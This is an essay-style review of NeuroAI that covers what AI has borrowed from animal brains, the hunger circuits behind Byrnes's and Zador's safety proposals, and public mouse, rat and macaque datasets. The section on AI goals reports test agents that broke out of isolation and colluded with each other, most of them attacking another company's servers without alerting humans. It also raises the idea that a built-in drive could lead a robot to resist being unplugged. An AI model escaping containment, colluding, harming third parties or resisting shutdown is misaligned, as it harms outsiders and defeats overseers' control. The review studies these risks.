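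Rats do something similar. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton showed that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later experiments showed that the cells for a whole route can fire again in the same order, many times faster than when the rat ran it.

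When Google DeepMind's researchers published the Breakout program in *Nature* in 2015, they described experience replay as biologically inspired. But Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, had introduced it under that name in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's experiment. An earlier hint had come from rats in 1989, when Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that place cells that had been active during the day fired more in sleep. But Lin had sufficient practical reasons to use replay, because trial and error is slow and using each experience only once is wasteful.

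Research on rats may have contributed more to a refinement of replay. In 2015 a DeepMind team led by Tom Schaul had the program replay steps with a large temporal-difference error more often, and the new version beat the old one on 41 of 49 games. The team cited evidence that rodents also replay rewarded or surprising events more often. But it also had a sound engineering reason for the change, because a program learns most from the steps it predicted badly.

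### Where the decisive ideas came from

Gershman concludes from the histories of convolutional networks and reinforcement learning that AI researchers drew loosely on the brain but "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction". He argues that this is to be expected, because nobody can read a principle of computation directly off a brain recording. An analyst first has to decide what kind of pattern to look for, and neuroscientists got many of their best ideas about patterns from other fields. Information theory gave them models of how the senses encode the world efficiently, and statistical physics gave them models of memory.

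Gershman accepts that inspiration from the brain is bound to be loose, since nobody wants to copy every detail, but he asks how engineers should choose which details to copy. They can't choose without a theory of what the circuit computes, and if any resemblance will do, "inspired by the brain" means almost nothing. He suggests looking for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in a brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for people who want human-like intelligence. Animals would then be used to check ideas that came from elsewhere.

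The three cases mostly support Gershman, though cat vision is a partial exception. The largest recent advance in AI also supports him. Around 2015, recurrent networks, which have loops as brains do, looked like the way forward for speech and language. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which has no such loops. The Transmitter's essay on the brain's "exclusive rights" explains how much it differs from a brain. A transformer handles word order by labelling each word with its position, and it keeps track of a conversation by taking in the whole text again at every step. Its central operation, attention, calculates how strongly each word relates to every other word by multiplying one set of activities by another. Neural networks usually multiply activities by connection strengths instead, and it is hard to see how neurons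 would multiply activities by each other.

Zador doesn't dispute this. He told the podcaster Paul Middlebrooks in 2024 that transformers are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI". This is a large concession from NeuroAI's best-known advocate, since almost every leading AI model is now a transformer or something close to it.

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to study how much neuroscience and AI take from each other. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026), he reports that the connection is real and gaining momentum but "narrow and tool-heavy". Neuroscientists take mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He judges that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience, though he still considers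 the brain the only known example of fully general intelligence.

The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page summarises two replies published alongside the analysis. One commentator thinks citations may understate the influence of neuroscience and suggests following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other points to the rising number of AI papers that draw on neuroscience, and to design choices in current AI tools that parallel supposed properties of the brain. Both points are reasonable, but citations can also overstate influence. For example, DeepMind's paper gave rats some of the credit for a method that Lin had published before the best-known rat experiment.

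Such a history would follow David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. According to the summary of The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with Sussillo from the same week in October, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something useful to AI in the long term. This would fit with Duarte's finding that mostly tools are crossing over to neuroscience now. The summary is also much more modest than the 2023 article, which asked for investment in neuroscience to accelerate AI.

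### Mechanisms that researchers hope to copy next

People who think AI can still learn from the brain tend to look at what current AI does badly. Mackenzie Mathis, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, has proposed adaptive intelligence as a goal, meaning systems that generalise, keep learning while they act, and adjust quickly when their surroundings change. Most language models, by contrast, keep the same connection strengths once training ends.

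In a 2017 experiment, Mathis and colleagues taught mice to pull a small joystick, then applied a force that pushed it off course. Over many pulls, the mice learned to compensate. When the researchers used light to silence the part of the cortex that receives touch and position signals from the forelimb, the mice could still pull the joystick and kept the correction they had already learned, but they stopped improving. So in the mouse, some of the machinery for updating a skill is separate from the machinery for using it. Engineers could try the same division in a robot, and it would be hard to discover by observing only the behaviour of mice.

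The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has attracted interest for a similar reason. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on many related tasks and then froze its connections. The network still adapted to new tasks, because training had turned its ongoing activity into a faster learning method. The researchers proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex in the same way, which would explain how an animal can adapt within a few trials even though its synapses change slowly. Here too the network came first, and the researchers used monkey data to show that the idea was plausible as an account of brains.

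Other researchers start from the brain's wiring. Richard Granger, Earl Miller and colleagues built a model from small circuits like those in the cortex and in the striatum, a deeper region involved in learning from reward. They gave it a task that monkeys had learned in Miller's laboratory, sorting patterns of dots into two categories. The model learned at about the same uneven pace as the monkeys, and its activity resembled theirs, although the researchers had not fitted it to the recordings. The activity of about a fifth of its cells predicted mistakes, and when the researchers went back to the monkey data, they found similar cells that nobody had noticed. This is strong evidence that the model captures something real about monkeys. But ordinary neural networks can easily sort dots into two groups, so the study gives engineers no particular reason to switch to this kind of model.

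The variety of cells in a brain is another candidate for copying. Artificial networks usually have similar units, while brains contain a great many types of neuron. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that diversity could show how to make AI better. But Gershman's question applies strongly here, because some of the variety may exist for reasons of growth, repair or energy supply that don't matter to a computer.

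### How hunger steers a learning brain

The most interesting current proposal concerns what a system wants, and here the mouse evidence is unusually good.

Mice have roughly ten thousand AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make, in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. They make up about one in 7,000 of the animal's neurons. According to The Transmitter, these cells are mostly quiet when an animal has eaten and become active when it goes without food or exercises for a long time. Hunger has no single location in the brain, however. Knowable Magazine's *Neurons that make us feel hangry* describes three systems that control eating. Activity in AgRP neurons feels unpleasant, some other areas sense fullness, and others make rich food pleasurable, which is why people with full stomachs still eat dessert.

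Researchers have tested what AgRP neurons do by destroying or activating them. In 2005 one group destroyed the cells in adult mice, which then stopped eating and starved. Mice that lost the same cells soon after birth coped well enough, so a young brain can compensate. In 2011 Scott Sternson's group used light to activate about 800 of the neurons in mice that had already eaten, and the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Mice also learned to avoid flavours and places they had experienced while researchers kept the neurons active, which fits the idea that the activity is unpleasant.

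These cells contain no map of the house and no memory of where the pantry is, so the same ten thousand cells would work equally well in a barn or a laboratory. They affect the rest of the brain by changing what counts as a reward. When a mouse is hungry, food becomes valuable, and the temporal-difference mechanism passes that value back to whatever predicts food, first the smell, then the gap under the pantry door, then the route that leads there. A tiny, largely inherited system makes food rewarding, and the large learning system works out how to find it.

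Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this a general theory of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series of posts on brain-like artificial general intelligence, he divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He describes the steering part as storing instructions written in the genome. For an undernourished animal, these include producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, slowing growth and reducing sensitivity to pain. The steering part can also act by itself, which makes sense for anything an animal must do from birth or must never get wrong. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes much the same division and compares the cortex to an untrained neural network, which could learn to drive a car or use language.

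This theory has to explain how simple inherited rules can influence complicated learned ideas. The genome can't contain a rule about spiders in books, because it can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent the word. In the proposed answer, the steering part of the brain has its own crude detectors, for instance for small scuttling things, which trigger a flinch. Another part of the brain then learns to predict the flinch from everything the cortex represents. Since the thought of a spider and the word "spider" both help to predict the flinch, they come to cause unease as well. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks AI researchers should look at this side of the brain. According to the summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he thinks the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions,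 not its architecture.

Researchers dispute how much of the brain learns from scratch, and Byrnes's sharp division simplifies the anatomy. Direct experiments support the narrower claim that a small group of cells can redirect a mouse's behaviour.

### From hunger to the goals of AI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They broke out and began to communicate, and about 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *What AI can learn from hunger* (Zador, The Transmitter, 2026) describes one agent that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" but carried on when another agent urged it to. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a human.

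Zador argues that the agents knew but did not care, and he defines both words in measurable terms. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. A language model's final round of training rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, but Zador describes the result as a veneer that comes off easily. In brains, a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger system, and he thinks AI safety researchers should learn from this.

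The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, treats the same idea as a research programme. It proposes inferring the objectives of the brain's learning systems from behaviour, recordings and anatomy, and using them when training AI. Byrnes is more worried. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the brain as running a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented, with innate drives as its reward function. If somebody invents it, developers will have to write their own reward function, and Byrnes calls using such an algorithm safely an open technical problem. He studies the hypothalamus mostly to find out what such a function must contain.

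Hunger may be a misleadingly easy case. Hunger cells respond to hormones in the blood and other signals of how much energy the body has stored. No comparable signal exists for whether an action harms somebody. Programmers could write a crude detector and hope that the learning system would generalise from it correctly, as in the spider example. People worry that AI would not do so in unfamiliar situations, although the agent at OpenAI had already recognised the harm.

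Evolution favoured hunger and sexual desire because they led to survival and offspring, but people with these drives still eat until they are ill and use contraception. An engineer who copied this arrangement might get a system that reliably follows its built-in drives but still does things its designers never intended. A strong drive can also override others. When researchers activated AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, in mice in 2016, the animals became more willing to enter places that frighten mice to get food. A copied drive could similarly weaken the caution that an engineer wants to protect.

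A clever enough learner can also change its own drives. Knowable Magazine reports that weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy act partly on AgRP neurons. People used what they had learned about hunger to reduce it, because they wanted other things more, such as health or a different body. Most people would call that a medical success, but if an AI system's safety depended on a small protected set of drives, a similar change would be the failure its designers feared most. Mice offer no evidence about how to prevent it, because they don't understand how their own drives work.

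Choosing the drives is another difficulty. Animals have drives to eat, escape and protect themselves, and a robot with a built-in urge to recharge its battery would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to unplug it. So engineers would want to copy how drives control learning, but not the drives themselves. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, examines how human-like an AI system's motives need to be for it to be safe. If those motives don't need to be very human-like, the hypothalamus is one of many possible designs, and engineers might do better with a method that no animal uses, as they did with the transformer.

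## The case for building AI without animals

The transformer succeeded even though its design drew little on brain research. People who see no need for animals in AI find this unsurprising, because aircraft had already succeeded without closely copying birds.

### Birds and aircraft

A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, whereas an aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from engines. Engineers could depart from the bird's design because they had worked out how moving air produces lift, and the physics is the same for feathers and aluminium. People who apply this analogy to AI see the brain as one solution to the problem of intelligence, shaped by demands that engineers can ignore, such as growth and repair. Computers also have advantages that no animal has. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton observed that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning,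 whereas a digital system could learn once and pass everything on to its copies.

Zador and colleagues call "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes" the usual refrain of researchers who think neuroscience no longer matters to AI. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and cite Otto Lilienthal, who wrote *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The history is right, but it supports only loose borrowing. Lilienthal's successors kept the curved wing but not the flapping, much as the builders of convolutional networks kept the layers of a cat's visual cortex without its variety.

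Their better reply is that the value of studying animals depends on what the machine is for. Aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match birds, and planes easily beat birds on speed, range and cargo. But if engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, Zador and colleagues say, they would be wise to watch closely how birds do it. In their view, AI is in that position because it aims to match people.

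This reply works for anyone who wants a robot to move through the world as an animal does. It proves less about AI in general, because the goal changes from human-level intelligence to animal-level sensorimotor skill. That skill matters to someone pursuing human-level intelligence only if it must come first, which is the point in dispute. Even the branch example doesn't clearly favor birds, since a small drone can hover using four rotors, which no bird has.

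### The bitter lesson and the squirrel

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on seventy years of AI research, that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the same budget buys about a hundred times as much after ten years. A program that searches further ahead or learns from more examples improves with each doubling, but a program built on an expert's rules mostly doesn't.

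Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to give programs a human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, when programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, teams that used statistics and much more computation beat teams that gave their programs knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or cylinders, then later replaced them with neural networks. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the people who supplied it, but then progress levelled off.

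Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them. This counts against much of the NeuroAI programme. Zador and colleagues want to use knowledge of each species' behaviour, body and brain to give artificial controllers "strong inductive biases", meaning built-in assumptions that steer what they learn. If Sutton is right, these biases would probably help an artificial rat walk sooner but limit its later progress.

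The lesson is compatible with Sutton's enthusiasm for squirrels, which is about how they learn and not what they know. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he called animal learning "a source of inspiration but not constraint". Temporal-difference learning came partly from animal experiments, but the algorithm contains nothing specific to those animals or experiments, and it can use as much computation as is available. In his essay, Sutton counts convolution, which engineers took partly from studies of cats, among the few built-in ideas that modern vision programs keep. So the lesson allows researchers to take general learning methods from animals, but it conflicts with copying an animal's particular skills or the detailed wiring behind them.

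A harder problem for Sutton is that squirrels may not learn the way he thinks they do. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, raised this in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) after listening to the Patel interview. His example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. A reinforcement learner with no prior training would start by twitching its muscles at random, and a zebra that started this way could not run so soon. Karpathy infers that evolution supplies a powerful starting point, and that much of what people call learning in animals is the brain maturing.

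If he is right, animals are poor evidence that one general method can learn everything from experience alone. The other usual example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without seeing any human games and then beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy accepts the result but calls Go "a harder version of tic tac toe", too small and closed for us to learn much from it about the real world. One could defend Sutton by arguing that evolution is itself a general method, a search through enormous numbers of bodies and brains. That would preserve his principle, but repeating the search would be impractical for engineers.

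Sutton told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and needn't hold for the next seventy years. His examples also come from fields where practice material was plentiful and easy to get. A program can play millions of games against itself within days, whereas a robot can gather physical experience only in real time. Knowledge borrowed from animals could therefore stay useful in robotics for longer than human knowledge did in chess.

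### Starting from human text

Kirsh's point that knowledge spreads through language much faster than genes can spread suggests a shortcut for AI, starting a machine from what people have written down. Patel made a similar argument to Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. An Arctic hunter must know how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely. No single person could reason all this out, so hunters imitate their elders, and the knowledge accumulates over generations. Patel said that no animal can go to the Moon or make semiconductors, and that researchers who want to replicate human intelligence should study what makes people special. Sutton accepted Henrich's account of culture but thought it a small addition to trial and error.

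Karpathy came to favour starting from text partly because of an earlier failure at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it rarely earned a reward and had almost nothing to learn from. Developers have since built agents of this kind on top of language models. "You have to get the language model first", Karpathy told Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Zador and colleagues instead recommend starting with animal skills.

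Karpathy describes AI developers as "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals. The ghosts are bodiless systems that imitate the documents people have put on the internet. He calls pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict this text, "our crappy evolution". A network with billions of connections needs a sensible starting point. Animals get theirs from evolution, which developers are not going to rerun, but they can use the text already on the internet instead.

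Patel objected to comparing pretraining with evolution because the genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so evolution must pass on a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed about the genome, but he thinks a network also develops general ways of solving problems as it finds patterns in text, which is closer to what evolution does. He would like to keep these abilities and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks agents rely on what they have memorised and do badly at anything the internet doesn't cover.

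Sutton disagrees on a more basic point. He argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it never acts, sees the consequence and corrects itself. When Patel pointed out that such models could already solve very hard mathematical problems, Sutton replied that the rules of mathematics are known in advance, whereas a learner has to find out how the physical world behaves. By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because training on the internet let them use vast amounts of computation, but the finite supply of text there will eventually limit them.

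On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel replied to this last point that fossil fuels will run out too, yet burning them did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then design successors that learn the way Sutton wants. The history of Go fits that forecast quite well. AlphaGo, which began with human games, was already beating the best players before AlphaZero showed that the games were unnecessary. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but he worries that researchers grow attached to it and are overtaken by people who don't.

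Karpathy himself thinks language models lack a good deal. He compares the transformer to a piece of cortex, because both can learn patterns in almost any kind of data, and he compares a model's step-by-step reasoning to the prefrontal cortex. But he sees no clear counterpart to the hippocampus, or to the amygdala, which he associates with emotions and instincts. He also thinks people have some process, probably during sleep, that turns the day's events into lasting changes in the brain. Language models have nothing like it. *Animals vs Ghosts* adds that curiosity, fun, play among many agents and culture are also worth taking from animals. In the 2025 interview he expected agents to need about a decade to become as useful as a human intern. That forecast looks too slow for software, where agents now often finish a day's work unaided.

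Rats have a hippocampus, an amygdala and a need for sleep, so Karpathy's list gives researchers a reason to keep studying their brain mechanisms. Sleeping rats, whose place cells repeat the day's routes, are an obvious place to look for the process he describes. But Karpathy says he is an engineer who wants to build useful things, and he doubts that anyone should set out to build an analogue of the brain. According to notes on a 2026 talk, also titled *Animals vs Ghosts*, he allowed that his contrast between animals and ghosts might be "a little bit of philosophizing".

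### Animal behaviour as a target

The sceptics' strongest argument is against the embodied Turing test, and critics of Turing's original test made much of it decades ago. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), by Hayes and Kenneth Ford, called passing the original test "not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". The AI researcher Luc Steels compared it to making a flying machine by producing something indistinguishable from a bird. A reader replied in *Re: Defining Intelligence* (2002), a message to a mailing list, that such a machine would definitely fly. Both are right, because passing a thorough test would prove that a machine had the abilities being tested, but failing wouldn't prove that it lacked them.

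An imitation test also rewards mistakes. In Turing's 1950 paper, the imaginary contestant has to add 34,957 and 70,764. It waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred, as a tired person's answer might be. An artificial rat would have to make mistakes too. Jaramillo and Zador's rats needed practice to sort sounds, so judges could easily spot an artificial one that sorted them perfectly from the first day. Copying a rat's errors would help a neuroscientist, because errors are clues to how the brain works, but it would make a sound classifier worse for an engineer.

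Much of what an animal does also depends on its body. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound. A robot with longer legs and a heavier trunk than a rat's would probably fall over if it copied a rat's steps. A robot with a laser scanner doesn't need to sweep whiskers back and forth to find a wall in the dark.

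Zador and colleagues want to start artificial animals in simulated habitats. Sutton and Javed distrust simulators that people write, because the real world always contains something the programmers left out. When their interviewer noted that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results, Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and correcting it. A simulated burrow or forest would presumably need the same work, and an artificial animal's skills would be limited by how long its makers kept correcting the simulation.

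According to *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, imitation tests are also all or nothing, with no indication of what a partial success would look like. Zador and colleagues have a reasonable answer. Besides the series of tests from worms to primates, they propose standard scoring and separate challenges for motor control, memory, generalisation and social behaviour. They also state the goal more loosely, as matching the skill of living animals. An artificial rat that outdid real ones could pass a test of skill, so the objection about errors no longer applies. But a test of skill needs the rat much less, because engineers can test whether a robot finds food, remembers a place or crosses a gap without having filmed a rat doing it.

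Few people outside neuroscience would have a use for a perfect artificial rat. Its value to AI depends on how easily engineers could adapt it to other species. Zador and colleagues expect this to be straightforward, but they cite no experiment in which anyone has done it. They infer it from the core skills that animals share and from how rapidly animals evolve new ones.

Shared skills are weak evidence of a shared core that engineers could reuse. Worms, fish and rats all approach food and avoid danger, but these skills are alike only when described very generally. The laboratory worm does it with 302 neurons and no legs, and it isn't obvious that any part of a controller for the worm would help with a rat. Even when evolution is rapid, natural selection tests large numbers of animals over many generations, which is a lot of work by an engineer's standards. A shared core would also weaken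 the case for starting with rats, because if nearly all animals have it, people do too, and researchers can film people doing the jobs they want robots to do. The rat's clear advantage is that laboratories can record from its brain. A test of behaviour alone doesn't use those recordings, although the stricter NeuroAI Turing test would.

Still, the claim is fairly easy to test. Researchers could train a controller on a simulated rat, move it to a simulated dog or human body, and measure how much less practice it needed than one trained from scratch. If the reduction were large, and grew as they added species, building an artificial rat would be a sensible first step even for engineers who aren't interested in rats themselves.

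## Behavioural and neural datasets from mice, rats and monkeys

Much of the data that laboratories have recorded from animals is free for AI developers to download. However, the largest brain recordings come from mice with their heads clamped in place, and most of the best recordings of natural movement do not include brain activity.

### How researchers make the data

Markerless pose tracking records the positions of an animal's body parts from film. Researchers previously scored film by eye or attached reflective markers to the animal. In 2018 Alexander Mathis, Mackenzie Mathis and colleagues released DeepLabCut, a markerless tracker. A researcher labels the nose, ears, paws and other points by hand in about 200 frames. A neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs then learns from those frames to estimate how likely each body part is to be at each location in an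 image. The program picks the most likely location for each part in every remaining frame. With two or more cameras in known positions, researchers can also recover depth, because each camera places the nose somewhere along a line and the lines cross at one point.

Tracking a few points on an animal's body can miss much of the movement related to its neural activity. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed recordings of more than 50,000 neurons in mice that licked left or right depending on the pitch of a tone. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from film of the animals' faces and paws, shot at 300 frames a second. Tracking the tongue, jaw and nose with DeepLabCut worked worst. A network that compressed each frame into 16 numbers explained about two and a half times as much of the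 variation, and a network trained directly on the pixels explained more than four times as much. A dataset that includes the original film is therefore more useful than one with only coordinates. The 16-number method did best in the medulla, part of the brainstem, but explained just 18% of the variation there.

For electrical recording, most large projects now use Neuropixels probes. Each is a silicon needle about a centimetre long and roughly as wide as a human hair, with recording sites all along it, and the standard model reads 384 of them at once. A spike from one neuron shows up on several neighbouring sites, strongest on the nearest. Spike-sorting software groups spikes with the same shape and spread and assigns each group to one cell, but it often can't separate cells that lie close together. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues,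 2025) describes the largest collection of this kind. The software found 621,733 groups, but only 75,708, about one in eight, passed strict tests for being a single neuron. The abstract gives the larger figure as the number of neurons, so comparing datasets by size requires checking which count each one uses.

*Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, July 2026) describes a probe with four times as many channels as the previous model. The researchers used two of these probes to record on 3,072 channels in mice that had learned to make complicated sequences of licks, and they could work out the details of the licking from neurons in more than 20 brain regions.

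In calcium imaging, a protein glows more brightly when calcium flows into a neuron as it fires. A two-photon microscope scans a laser across the brain through a glass window in the skull and measures the glow of each cell. *Rastermap* (Stringer, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings of up to 70,000 mouse neurons at once, about half a percent of the neurons in the cortex. Recording that many meant measuring each neuron only about three times a second, whereas an electrode probe can time a spike to within a thousandth of a second. The glow also takes a good part of a second to fade, so spikes in quick succession blur together. The laser reaches only the upper part of the brain, while a single probe can record from several regions along its length.

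To map the wiring between neurons, researchers have to kill the animal. They cut the tissue into slices about 40 nanometres thick, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to follow every cell from slice to slice. At that scale they can see individual synapses. The software sometimes fuses two cells or splits one, and people correct these errors by hand, which is slow. A wiring map alone shows which neurons connect but not when they fired.

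### Mice

The International Brain Laboratory is a group of laboratories that agreed to run the same experiment on the same equipment. For its brain-wide map, published in *Nature* in September 2025, 12 laboratories in Europe and the US inserted 699 Neuropixels probes into 139 mice and recorded from 279 brain areas. Anthony Zador and Anne Churchland, who co-wrote the 2023 NeuroAI article, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

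In the task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse has up to a minute to bring it to the centre by turning a small wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The patch varies from obvious to very faint, and some trials are blank. After the first 90 trials, the patch appears on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of 20 to 100 trials, and then the favoured side switches without warning. Blank trials help separate what a mouse expects from what it sees, because it has only its expectation to go on. The mice were right on 81.4% of all trials and 58.7% of the blank ones. An animal that always knew the favoured side could get 80% of the blank trials right within these stretches, so the mice used the pattern, but far from fully. They took about five to ten trials to adjust after a switch.

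The map covers about 300,000 decisions, from 459 sessions averaging 645 trials each. Meshulam and colleagues found activity related to the coming movement almost everywhere in the brain, while fewer areas carried information about the picture. This makes it harder to isolate a decision-making module in the mouse brain to copy in AI, although much of the activity may only reflect a movement that other areas started. Visitors to the laboratory's website can browse the recordings before downloading them.

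The Allen Institute in Seattle standardises its recordings by using one team, one set of instruments and one set of films. For its Visual Coding collection, it imaged about 60,000 neurons in 243 mice while the animals watched gratings, photographs and clips from the Orson Welles film *Touch of Evil*. It later used Neuropixels probes to record about 100,000 groups of spikes from 58 mice shown similar stimuli. The mice could run on a wheel, but nothing they did changed the film or earned them a reward, so the recordings are of little use for studying choice, though they are good for studying vision.

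The IARPA project MICrONS published its main results in *Nature* in April 2025. The researchers first imaged about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched films. They then sliced the same cubic millimetre of brain and mapped more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. For some of these neurons, anyone can look up both what the cell responded to and which cells it connected to. By the time of publication, people had corrected the reconstructed wiring of only a small fraction of the cells, and no one can tell from a single mouse how much of its wiring is unique to it. The map is available on the MICrONS Explorer website.

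The largest new collection of 2026 also comes from mouse visual cortex. For *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on calcium recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice in 323 sessions. The mice ran on a wheel while watching clips from feature films and sports videos, photographs, and artificial patterns such as drifting stripes and moving dots. In April the group promised to release the whole collection within six months. Some data from the same line of work was already available through Sensorium, a pair of public competitions in 2022 and 2023 to predict how mouse neurons respond to images and films. Willeke and colleagues tested their models on seven mice from those competitions.

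The best-known mouse datasets that record behaviour but not neural activity come from the Multi-Agent Behavior project (MABe). Its 2021 dataset, CalMS21, contains tracked poses of pairs of mice, one of them an intruder in the other's cage. Experts labelled more than a million frames as attack, mounting, close investigation or something else, and another six million frames have poses but no labels. The project's 2025 competition on Kaggle, a data science site, was much larger, with over 400 hours of footage and more than 30 kinds of behaviour. The footage came from more than 20 recording set-ups with different cages, cameras and tracked points, which makes it a more realistic test than footage from one laboratory.

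### Rats

Rat 7M, the standard motion-capture dataset for rats, appeared in 2021. Timothy Dunn, Jesse Marshall, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues attached 20 reflective markers to each of five rats, some through piercings because rats pull off markers glued to their fur. Twelve motion-capture cameras tracked the markers in three dimensions while six colour cameras filmed the rats exploring an arena. The dataset contains about seven million frames, but the six colour cameras filmed the same moments at 30 frames a second, so it covers only 10.8 hours of behaviour.

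Dunn and colleagues used the marker positions to train a network called DANNCE to find a rat's joints in three dimensions from the colour film alone. With a small number of extra hand-labelled frames, it then worked on mice, marmosets and small birds. The ability to detect poses can therefore transfer between species, but this doesn't show that a controller for a simulated rat could be adapted as easily to another animal, which Zador and colleagues expect. Researchers have also trained controllers for simulated rats on this kind of motion capture, and some have recorded the real rats' brain activity during the capture, which is still rare with such detailed measurements of movement.

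### Macaques

The largest public set of macaque responses to pictures is the THINGS ventral stream dataset, which Paolo Papale, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues in Amsterdam published in 2025. The ventral stream is the chain of cortical areas that lets primates recognise objects. The researchers implanted about a thousand electrodes in each of two monkeys, across early, middle and late stages of the chain, and showed them 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The monkeys saw most photographs only once, to maximise variety. They saw another 100 photographs 30 times each, so that users can measure how much responses to the same picture vary and take that variation into account when judging a model's predictions. Each electrode records the combined activity of nearby cells, so the data do not separate single neurons. The files are on GIN, a data-sharing service for neuroscientists.

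The Neural Latents Benchmark (2021) covers movement and thought in monkeys, using four recordings, each from one macaque. One monkey reached around barriers on a screen, another reached for targets in random places, a third felt bumps to its arm as it reached, and the fourth reproduced time intervals. The recordings contain between 54 and 182 neurons each, 431 in all. Entrants build a model from some of the neurons, and the organisers score how well it predicts the spikes of the others, which are hidden. The recordings have few neurons compared with those from mice, but the monkeys' tasks are harder.

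Other groups have collected images of macaque poses. OpenMonkeyPose (2020) has 195,228 labelled images of macaques moving freely in a large enclosure, filmed by 62 cameras. MacaquePose (2021) has more than 13,000 photographs, many taken in zoos, with 17 labelled points on each monkey. Both are mainly useful for training software that tracks monkeys. Most of the data are single frames or short clips, so they would be of little use for teaching a robot to climb like a macaque.

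Many neural recordings from all these species are stored in the DANDI archive, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds through its BRAIN Initiative. The archive is free to use and stores files in a common format, so a program written for one laboratory's data can usually read another's. Its recordings include the four in the Neural Latents Benchmark and the mouse recordings that Wang and colleagues analysed.

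| Dataset | Animals | Contents | What the animals did | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-wide map (2025) | 139 mice | 75,708 well-isolated neurons in 279 areas | Turned a wheel towards a picture | International Brain Laboratory website |
| Allen Visual Coding, imaging | 243 mice | About 60,000 neurons | Watched images and films | Allen Institute website, DANDI |
| Allen Visual Coding, probes | 58 mice | About 100,000 groups of spikes | Watched images and films | Allen Institute website, DANDI |
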